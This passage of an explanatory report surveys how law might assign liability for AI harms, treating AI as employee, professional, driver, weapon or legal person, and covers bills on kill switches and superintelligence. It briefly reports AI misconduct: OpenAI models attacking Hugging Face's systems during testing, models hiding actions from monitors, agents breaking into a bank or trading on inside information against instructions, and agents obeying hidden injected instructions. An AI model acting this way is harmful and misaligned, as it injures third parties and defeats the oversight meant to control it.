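The Restatement's test handles this better, since the agent was still trying to serve the hospital. But the test depends on what the employee intended, and courts would struggle to apply it to software. Lior's rule has no exception for frolics, so courts would not have to decide what the software intended. That is a good reason to adopt the rule, even though her description of how AI behaves is out of date.

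### No wages, no career and no liability

Pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal don't motivate software. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that programming an AI to care about its own resources would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. The fact that these incentives don't work on software is a fairly weak objection to employer liability, because the rule motivates the employer, who can control the software directly. For example, a hospital that has to pay for its AI agent's mistakes can remove the agent's access to drug orders.

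*How to Count AIs* raises the more serious problem that the law can't hold an AI liable for its own wrongs. Human employees are liable for theirs even when the employer is liable too. The article's example is a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage under a legal system that could hold only Wal-Mart responsible. Wal-Mart can't know every employee's plans, but the employee knows their own and can choose not to kill anyone. Employer liability will therefore prevent less harm when the worker is software, though victims still need someone to pay them.

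According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), an employer may also lack the control over an autonomous AI that the doctrine requires. But that standard requires more control than employers have over people. A delivery firm can't stop its driver from glancing at her phone while driving, but it has the right to direct her work. A company that sets an AI agent's tasks and can shut it down arguably has as much control.

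The objection that has persuaded lawyers in Britain is that an AI system has no liability of its own. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a statement on how the law of England and Wales applies to harm from AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the taskforce concluded a company can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is liable. An AI system is not a legal person, so it has no liability for the company to take on. A hospital could still be vicariously liable for a nurse who misused an AI system. The statement doesn't bind judges, but they will probably take it seriously.

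American courts reason similarly. Lior cites one that described the master's liability as "limited to that of the servant", and she accepts that the person behind an AI would technically be primarily rather than vicariously liable. The distinction wouldn't matter to the victim, but it might matter to the company, because Lior notes that an insurance policy can cover vicarious liability but not this kind of primary liability.

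A legislature could remove the difficulty. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, an article in the *Osgoode Hall Law Journal*, proposes a category of "pure legal agents without legal personhood" and would make deployers liable for wrongful harm their machines cause in the course of deployment. Diamantis has become more doubtful about such schemes. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), he sets out what a good model of vicarious liability would achieve and finds that most available models fail.

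English law already produces a similar result through "non-delegable" duties, which an organisation keeps even when it gives the work to someone else. If a National Health Service trust buys a diagnostic system and a defect in it harms a patient, the trust can't avoid liability by blaming the developer, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) explain. It can ask the developer to contribute. According to Mishcon de Reya, the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. Such duties are rare, though. They can protect patients, schoolchildren and prisoners, but would not normally help a customer overcharged by a shop's AI.

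### Does any law treat AI as an employee?

No statute in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to make a company liable for an AI system as if it were an employee, and none of the main AI bills in Congress would do so. The nearest thing to an official endorsement came in 2019, when an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that a company using autonomous technology in the way it would use human helpers should be as liable for the technology as for those helpers. The Commission's 2022 proposals instead dealt with defective products and proof of fault.

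Businesses often compare AI to an employee. In July 2024 the software company Lattice announced that it would give "digital workers" official employee records, with managers and goals, but it dropped the plan within days after widespread criticism. In Congress, the comparison usually concerns jobs. Hawley and Warner's AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, introduced in November 2025, would make companies report how many people they lay off because of AI. If a company replaced a claims adjuster with AI, it would have to report the layoff, but the bill would not affect who pays if the AI wrongly rejected a claim.

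### Could AI be a professional?

Doctors, nurses and therapists need a licence, which they can lose, and courts judge their work by the standards of their profession. Under England's Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did. The test still applies when clinicians use AI, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the taskforce also thinks professionals may be liable for *not* using AI when a competent colleague would have. Both positions treat AI as the professional's equipment.

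The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would change that for prescriptions. Federal law lets a pharmacist dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law". The bill would add AI to the meaning of that phrase if it met two conditions:

- a state statute authorises the AI to prescribe the drug in question;
- the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the AI under its rules for medical devices or emergencies.

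The second condition may be easier to meet than it sounds. One of the routes it lists, 510(k), generally requires only that a device be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The text also doesn't specify that the FDA must have reviewed the AI for prescribing, so it would be up to the states to require that.

The bill's sponsor, David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, had raised the idea at a June 2024 hearing. He asked Brian Miller, a hospital doctor, whether AI with data from a patient's wearable devices could "write the script", at least at a basic level. Miller, who had just given the example of software that adjusts the dose of blood pressure medicine while the patient stays at home, replied "Absolutely", according to *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024), a transcript by the journalist Gabby Miller. In Stewart's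 *This Bill Could Make It Legal for AI to Prescribe Medicine* (2025), doctors who study AI were more cautious about the bill and wanted more research first.

The bill is one sentence long apart from its title, and it doesn't mention liability. A human prescriber can be sued for malpractice and lose her licence. An AI "practitioner" would have no assets, and losing its authorisation would matter only to the company that sells it. If it prescribed a dangerous combination of drugs, the patient would have to sue that company or the clinic on other legal grounds, such as a product defect. An earlier bill with the same content expired, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, and PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* lists the current one as still in committee.

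### AI that claims to have a licence

Several states have instead restricted AI systems from being presented as licensed professionals. An Oregon law passed in 2025 bars any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using titles such as "registered nurse". California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI systems from using terms or phrases that suggest a licensed health professional is giving the care. The GUARD Act, a federal bill, would require chatbots to disclose that they are not licensed professionals.

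Nevada and Illinois are stricter about mental health. Nevada bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. Illinois's 2025 law also limits such claims, and it bars AI from making therapeutic decisions independently or conducting therapy with clients. Licensed therapists can still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, some record-keeping. A violation can cost up to $10,000.

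A ban on titles is easy to enforce, since an investigator only has to read what the chatbot wrote. But it leaves a large gap, because a chatbot can give a suicidal teenager terrible advice without claiming to be a psychologist. The Illinois law covers more cases, but it has to define therapy, and it exempts peer support and self-help materials. A general-purpose chatbot that comforts someone after a divorce could plausibly be covered or exempt.

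### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has let AI do part of a doctor's job without waiting for Congress. Its AI Policy Act set up an office that can relax state rules for companies testing AI. In January 2026, the state announced that a system from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for common long-term conditions. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for the system, much as a doctor would.

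A second pilot began on 5 October 2026. It lets an AI from Nolla Health issue *new* prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, according to *Becker's Hospital Review*. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Supervision loosens in three stages.

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
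| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

Hospitals train young doctors in roughly the same way, giving them independence gradually. The approach works well for finding common errors but less well for rare ones. If the system made a serious mistake with 1% of patients, there would be a 37% chance that the first 100 cases contained no such mistakes, but less than a 1% chance that all 500 were free of them. If it made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that the physician would get through all 500 cases without seeing one.

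That risk seems acceptable for acne creams, which seldom do lasting harm, but 500 cases would be far too few for a blood thinner. Utah's limits on what the system can prescribe therefore matter as much as the physician's reviews. The pilot may also test the federal rule that Schweikert wants to change, because someone could argue that no licensed practitioner wrote the prescriptions from the 101st patient on.

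### Who is driving?

Legislators have given software the role of driver more often than any other human role. In November 2015 Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for vehicles, how those standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The regulations defined the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, and nobody could sit there in Google's car.

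NHTSA replied in February 2016 that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver. If no occupant can drive the car, it reasoned, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". But it added that this "does not end the inquiry". One standard requires a brake that works "by means of a foot control", which assumes a human driver. Another requires warning lights that the driver can see, and NHTSA had no test for whether a light is visible to a computer. So Google would need an exemption or a change in the rules.

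The letter also did not shift liability. It covered only federal standards for building cars, and only the design that Google had described. IndustryWeek reported that Anthony Foxx, then the transportation secretary, called the interpretation significant but said manufacturers still had to prove their vehicles met the standards.

State laws differ on who is responsible when an automated vehicle drives badly. Florida's law treats the automated driving system as the operator while it is engaged. Texas's 2017 law makes the system's owner the operator, but only for judging compliance with traffic laws. It also considers the system licensed to drive.

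Texas's rule is the more practical of the two, because an owner can pay a fine. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no human driver. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send the manufacturer a notice instead. But holding the owner responsible works best for taxi fleets. If a family buys a car that drives itself, the Texas rule might make them answer for a red light that the software ran while they were asleep.

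### The British answer

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 avoids that result by moving responsibility to a company. Before a car can count as self-driving, the government must authorise it, and an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how the car drives. The entity must show that it has a good reputation, has enough money and can carry out its duties.

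The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, she can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, such as for speeding. She remains responsible for things such as insurance and seat belts, and she must stay fit to drive because the car may signal her to take over. Her immunity ends once she has had enough time to do so. Some vehicles will have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator must oversee those.

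If an authorised car keeps running red lights, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Managers can go to prison for withholding safety information or giving false safety information. An injured pedestrian doesn't have to wait for any of this, because under a 2018 act the car's insurer pays them first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

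| Rule | Who is the driver or operator | What the rule decides |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA letter, 2016 | The driving system | How some federal vehicle standards apply |
| Florida | The driving system | Who counts as operator under state traffic law |
| Texas, 2017 | The system's owner | Who answers for traffic violations |
| UK, 2024 | An authorised company is responsible for the driving | Authorisation, penalties and the user's immunity |

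The British scheme is the best developed of the four because it gives the person in the car, the company behind the software and the insurer separate responsibilities that each can carry out. It is still largely untested, and the government did not plan to have the whole scheme in force until the second half of 2027.

### Why roles suit narrow systems

Authorised self-driving cars in Britain must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A regulator can use that standard because everyone broadly knows what driving involves, and police and insurers have decades of records on how often people crash. Similarly, dermatologists agree on most of how to treat acne, so a physician can tell whether an AI's prescription is right.

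Even opponents of AI regulation tend to accept rules of this kind. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the June 2024 hearing that he had "no problem with existing licensing schemes" in narrow fields such as medicine and driverless cars, but he objected to a new licence for all AI.

A general-purpose agent doesn't work in a single field. In one morning it might negotiate a lease, rewrite a payroll program and tell an employee how to treat a rash. A state could require a separate licence for each job, but the agent can switch jobs mid-conversation, and the user and developer might not notice when it starts to practise medicine.

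Exams made for people would not help much either. A medical exam covers a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and examiners can assume that a candidate who passes also has ordinary common sense. They don't check whether the candidate would obey instructions that a stranger had hidden in a patient's referral letter, which might be the most important thing to test in an AI agent.

Licensing also relies on the holder staying the same. The doctor who passed her exams last year is the one who sees patients this year, but a company can replace a model overnight. If Nolla Health changed its system's model after the 500th patient, the physician's earlier reviews would be evidence about the old system. A regulator could require the company to restart the reviews with each new version. That is feasible for one acne service, but much less so for a general agent that its developer updates every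 few weeks and companies use for thousands of different jobs.

Some of those jobs have no human standard for courts to apply. The European expert group suggested that once technology outperforms people, courts should compare it with other technology that the company could have used. That could work for cars, since several companies make them and regulators can compare their crash rates. It would be much harder for an agent that directs 400 other agents around the clock, because no person has ever done that job and each company may set it up differently.

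## Who is responsible if AI is a weapon?

Someone who shoots a neighbour has to pay for the injury, but the company that made the gun usually doesn't. Governments control weapons less through lawsuits than through rules on who can make, sell and own them. Treating AI as a weapon would therefore leave liability mainly with the user, as treating it as a tool does, but would add much stricter controls on who can have it.

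Members of Congress who compare AI to weapons are nearly always arguing about how the government should control it, and they reach opposite conclusions. Some liken AI to a dangerous material such as enriched uranium, which the government should license, track and sometimes ban. Others see AI as the object of an arms race and want the government to remove the rules that slow its own side down.

### Uranium or an arms race

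In 2023, people who compared AI to nuclear technology mostly wanted more control over AI. At the May hearing, Graham asked for licences like those for power plants, and Altman suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In June, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont still argues this way. In March, he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress. The bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards, and its findings quote Elon Musk calling AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In September, Sanders warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The same week, President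 Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

Politicians in both parties now often compare AI to an arms race, as Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* shows. In January 2026, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the country "is in an AI arms race with China". His committee was considering a bill to let the president waive some environmental rules for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, another Kentucky Republican, said the United States was close to losing because China was building coal-fired power plants, and argued for more American coal.

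Other members use the race to argue for new restrictions. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to limit sales of the most advanced chips to China. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said a bill requiring some chips to verify their location was about "winning the AI arms race". The full title of the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bipartisan Senate bill on exports, includes the words "Weaponizable Advanced Technology". People who talk about the race tend to want fewer rules for American developers and more for exports.

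The actual nuclear arms race is a poor argument for deregulation at home. The United States built tens of thousands of warheads even though Congress made plutonium and enriched uranium government property in 1946 and American companies could not own them until 1964.

It is also hard to know which country is winning because, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, the definition of AI affects which measurements people use. A country could lead in published research and trail in chips. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried at a January hearing that members "just keep saying it", and asked what strategies they had. A Senate bill in the previous U.S. Congress tried to satisfy both sides by calling on the government to address "extreme risks" from AI while helping American developers keep their advantage over foreign adversaries.

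### Export controls on models

Export law has come closest to treating an AI model as a weapon. The United States requires licences to export many "dual-use" goods, such as certain viruses and machine tools, which have both civilian and military uses. In January 2025, in Joe Biden's last week as president, the Commerce Department added the weights of advanced AI models to the list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers.

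The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights. An American developer could have let a Brazilian bank use such a model over the internet, but would have needed a licence to give the bank a copy. The Biden administration had defended the rule as a way to protect America's lead. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation.

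China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), the draft also covers chip design and large computing clusters. It would add 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require licences for the other 26. The state-run China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) gives national security as one of the aims.

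The Chinese draft treats copies of a model differently from access to it, much as the American rule did. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through a programming interface. A Chinese company could let a French hospital use a model running in Shanghai, but might need a licence to install it on the hospital's own computers.

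The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, whereas governments still control plutonium after its owner gives it away. The exemption is sensible, because a government can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. But it means a secret model can need a licence when a published model with the same abilities does not.

### Tests at the Energy Department

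The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill in the U.S. Congress, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI. The department's laboratories design America's nuclear weapons, so they have experience with classified work on dangerous technology. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The testers would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include a risk that a foreign adversary weaponises the system.

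Developers would have to take part in the programme before releasing a model, but the bill does not require the model to pass. It gives the energy secretary no express power to keep a dangerous model off the market. The secretary would instead recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days. The programme would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", roughly what Congress did with uranium in 1946.

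Some of the bill's definitions are too broad for a law about catastrophes. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where an AI system acts against its instructions. A model that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200 would meet that definition. The broad wording may do little harm while the programme only collects data, but it would matter if Congress later attached penalties to such incidents. Roll Call reports that Blumenthal was still urging support for the bill in September 2026.

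### The kill switch

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during internal testing. Days later, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their models, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*. Lieu said that AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that powerful systems "can go rogue".

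The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to report a "covered incident" within 15 days, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitor or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The homeland security secretary could then order the company to cut off users or shut the model down. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but this would not suspend the order. It could also go to court.

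The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. A covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its models at the time. The government could reasonably answer that this wasn't red-teaming, because red-teaming under the bill takes place in a controlled environment, and an environment from which a model attacks another company isn't controlled. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

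A kill switch also works only on computers that the company controls. It would not stop a copy that someone had stolen or downloaded.

### The ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026, is the most restrictive of these proposals. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. Developers of advanced AI would then need a charter from the department.

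The bill also bans any system that shows at least one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to automate AI research, deceive humans, modify its own functions and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use, because Sanders and Casar have said that today's models can automate research and hack into computers.

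Reason's objection seems right. Even Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, arguably had the capacity to deceive humans, since it bluffed. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines superintelligence much more narrowly, covering only a system that combines long autonomous operation, human-level ability in most fields, and the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control.

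The law on chemical weapons handles precursors better. Thiodiglycol is a precursor of mustard gas, but manufacturers also use it in ballpoint pen ink. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows it, but companies that handle more than a certain amount have to declare it, and inspectors can visit them. A similar rule for AI would require developers to report models that could automate research, and would ban only models with a more dangerous combination of abilities.

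In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose prison terms of up to 20 years for violators and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which presumably means dissolution. They liken the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, though federal law is harsher on people who build an atomic bomb, who face at least 25 years. Bomb-makers know what they are making, but an AI developer may not know what a model can do until after training it, and the bill's criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations.

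In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI should be a priority for the next Congress.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who has the duty | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US control on model weights | Exporting unpublished weights of a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | The exporter | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilful violations | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
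| China's draft controls | Exporting a listed technology | The exporter | Fines or prosecution under existing trade law | Draft |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Training with over 10²⁶ operations | The developer | At least $1 million a day | In Senate committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing power, and at least $500 million in yearly revenue | The company that operates the system and sells access | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for violating the emergency shutdown rules | In House committee |
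| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or one precursor trait; 10²⁵ operations for the pause | Anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys the system | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" for companies | Introduced, not passed |

### Gun makers and military contractors

None of the penalties in the table would go to victims. If Congress gave AI the legal status of a gun, victims could even be worse off than if it treated AI as an ordinary product.

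The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with the guns. One exception applies when a company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and this caused the harm. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School relied on that exception when they sued Remington over its advertising, and the company's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. But in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels.

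Guns are also outside the authority of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can order the recall of a dangerous toaster. An injured person would therefore have more legal protection if the law followed Blumenthal's comparison of AI to a toaster than if it treated AI like a rifle.

A similar shield for AI developers would probably block many lawsuits like those over the Florida State University shooting, where a person committed the crime. It might not protect a developer whose agent broke into a bank without being told to, because no criminal would have misused the agent.

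Companies that build weapons for the military have another defence. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and David Boyle, its co-pilot, drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, and water pressure would have held it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

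1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment matched them.
3. The contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

An AI developer could struggle to meet the first condition. The Pentagon can approve a drawing of a hatch, but nobody can write precise specifications for everything a trained model will do. A contract might specify only that a targeting system must identify tanks correctly 98% of the time. If the system mistook an ambulance for a tank, a court would have to decide whether the government had approved that behaviour or only the accuracy requirement.

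The developer may not need that defence if the harm happens in combat. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Some of the victims' relatives sued the United States and the makers of the ship's Aegis air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. It reasoned that neither owes a duty of care to people the military directs force against, even by mistake.

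### Abnormally dangerous activities

Other dangerous things carry more liability. American courts apply strict liability to blasting with dynamite, for example, because they treat it as an abnormally dangerous activity. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

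Courts have mostly refused to impose strict liability for making or selling guns, because the danger comes from what buyers do with them. They consider the activity as well as how dangerous the object is. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic, flammable chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner held that the chemical's manufacturer was not strictly liable for shipping it, because proper care would have prevented the leak.

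By that reasoning, courts would probably not treat AI in general as abnormally dangerous, because chatbots are commonly used, with millions of people using them every day. Connecting an untested hacking agent to the internet is a much better candidate for that label, since few companies do it and the agent might escape even if the company is careful. Legislatures would probably have to create any wider strict liability for AI developers.

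In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress combined strict rules for the nuclear industry with protection for it. The Act requires American reactor operators to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Victims of the worst accidents don't have to prove negligence. In return, the Act caps the industry's liability, at roughly $16 billion in recent years. An AI developer that asks for nuclear-style licensing could also ask for a similar cap on its liability.

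### How a model differs from plutonium

Fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that makes a bomb work, is scarce and physical. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If inspectors counted 100 kilograms last year and find 92 now, they know something is wrong.

An AI model is a file. One with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts the company's models won't detect the theft. Unlike stolen plutonium, the stolen copy can also be duplicated.

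Uranium also has civilian uses, so AI's civilian uses alone are a weak objection to comparing it to a weapon. But reactors usually run on uranium enriched to about 5%, while a weapon typically needs about 90%, so regulators can permit one and restrict the other. By contrast, the same AI model can find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank or for a thief. Regulators would have to judge the user's intent, which they can't measure by examining the model.

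The threshold for plutonium depends on physics, since less than the critical mass can't sustain a chain reaction, but training computation has no such point. The superintelligence ban would pause work at 10²⁵ operations, while the Risk Evaluation Act would require tests only above 10²⁶. Better training methods can also make a smaller model as capable as an older, larger one. If the computation needed for the same result halved each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ a year from now and would no longer exceed the Risk Evaluation Act's threshold.

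The Kill Switch Act bases coverage on cost instead. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, so the bill would cover the model. If the rent fell to $1 an hour, the same training would cost about $69 million, and the bill would not cover the model. The bill does require the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to update its definitions every year. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agency would decide which companies and models are covered.

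### Counting the chips

People who favour the nuclear comparison have a good reply, which is to control the hardware. Finishing that training in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips, which would fill large buildings, use a lot of electricity and come from a few manufacturers. Inspectors could count the chips much as the IAEA counts centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

Several of the bills already take this approach. The bill Mast supports would require certain chips to have security mechanisms that verify their location. The Risk Evaluation Act would ask the Energy Department to propose automatic monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. Sanders's proposed moratorium would go further by stopping the construction of data centers.

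Counting chips works much better for monitoring who trains a model than who runs one. Someone who steals a finished model might need only a few dozen chips to run it, and inspectors would struggle to find so few. A developer could also make training harder to detect by splitting it among several sites or renting chips abroad, though a licensing system could require cloud companies to report large customers. Hardware controls therefore suit a rule about who may build the most advanced models, but they would do much less to track a model after its weights leaked.

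The Institute for Law & AI warns that proposals for an "IAEA for AI" come with assumptions about which problems need international rules and whether such a body is feasible. One assumption is that a government can always find the dangerous material. A government can probably find AI's equivalent of the enrichment plant, but not necessarily its equivalent of the uranium.

### Weapon, soldier or dog?

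In war, AI can literally be a weapon. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons covers systems that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Lawyers still disagree about what such a system most resembles, and the answer affects who is responsible for its mistakes.

Suppose an autonomous drone destroys a school bus it mistook for an army truck. If the drone is a weapon, the people who approved and launched it are responsible, and so is their state. If it is more like a combatant, it would have to tell civilians from soldiers by itself, and it would be accused of the war crime. But a court can't usefully imprison a drone, and its commander might escape blame by arguing that the drone was a subordinate who disobeyed.

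An animal is somewhere in between, since it can act unpredictably but has no legal duties. During the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. Some reportedly ran back towards Soviet tanks, because they had trained with those. The dogs are a good comparison for a machine-learning system that meets something its training didn't cover. The comparison also puts responsibility on the handlers, who chose how to train the dogs and when to release them.

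In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018), the law professor Rebecca Crootof rejects all of these comparisons. She argues that "weapon" understates the system's capacity for independent action, while "combatant" and "animal" overstate it. She also objects that each comparison suggests a single physical body. A system could instead be a swarm of 200 drones that share software and divide up targets.

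The weapon comparison is still the best of the three for deciding who is responsible for the attack on the bus, because it keeps responsibility with people. In 2019 the countries negotiating on autonomous weapons at the UN agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines. But war crimes generally require someone to act intentionally or recklessly, and a commander who had good reason to trust the drone did neither. Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be accountable for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons, even when no individual is guilty of a crime. The families on the bus would then have a claim against the state, though national courts usually can't order a foreign government to pay for what its forces did in a war.

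## Could the AI system itself be held responsible?

Nobody can usefully sue an AI system today. A court would first have to recognise it as a legal person, able to hold rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, found only one government that may have given an AI this status. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference that a humanoid robot called Sophia was a citizen, but it never released documents to confirm this, and the announcement was probably a publicity stunt.

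Some lawyers think the law will soon need a way to hold the AI itself responsible. Kaste (2026), in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*, gives the example of an AI that controls a bank account and is told to invest legally but trades on inside information. If nobody at the company wanted or expected the crime, prosecutors may have nobody to convict. "There is a hole in the law," the former federal judge Katherine Forrest told Kaste.

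### Companies and ships

A legal person doesn't need a mind. A company can't think or feel, but it can own a factory, sign a lease and owe damages to a cyclist its van has hit. This works because the company has its own money and because people run it. A court can order the company to pay and can imprison directors who took part in a fraud.

Shareholders normally lose only what they invested. If a company has $50,000 and owes a victim $2 million, the victim gets at most $50,000 unless a court "pierces the corporate veil" and makes the owners pay. Courts do this only in unusual cases, such as fraud.

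Ships are a closer comparison for AI because a ship is a physical thing that people own. American maritime law lets an injured person sue the ship itself. A court officer seizes it, and the court can sell it to pay the claim, though the owner usually gets it back by posting a bond.

In *The China* (1868), a steamship hit a brig near New York because its pilot was careless. State law had required the ship to take a pilot, so its owners could argue that they should not be liable for his actions. The Supreme Court held the ship itself liable anyway. The owners still paid, but only up to the value of the ship.

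An AI agent normally has no money, and seizing it may be pointless. A ship is valuable and a court can hold it in port, but a copy of a model that anyone can download for free would fetch nothing at auction. Forrest also wonders how a court would try a model that is "everywhere in the cloud" but not in a Manhattan courthouse.

### Europe's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament raised the idea of AI personhood in a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robots. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, led the work on the resolution, which passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. It created no rights or duties. It asked the European Commission, when drafting new laws, to consider measures to help compensate people for harm, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a public register of robots.

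Under the last option on the list, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could, in the long term, become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution did not settle where a robot would get the money. Another option would have limited the liability of manufacturers, owners and users who paid into a fund, so a victim with a very large claim might have recovered less than under ordinary law.

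In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter to the Commission against the proposal. They wrote that it overestimated what robots could do and relied too much on science fiction. They also argued that no existing model of personhood suited a robot. Under the model for human beings, a robot would acquire human rights, such as the right to be paid. Under the model for companies, it would need people to represent and direct it.

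The objection about robots' abilities is much weaker now that AI agents can do a day's work without supervision. The objection about companies is still good, because if people direct a robot, the victim can already sue them.

The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. The expert group that advised the Commission in 2019 saw no need for it, and in October 2020 Parliament reversed its position and said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

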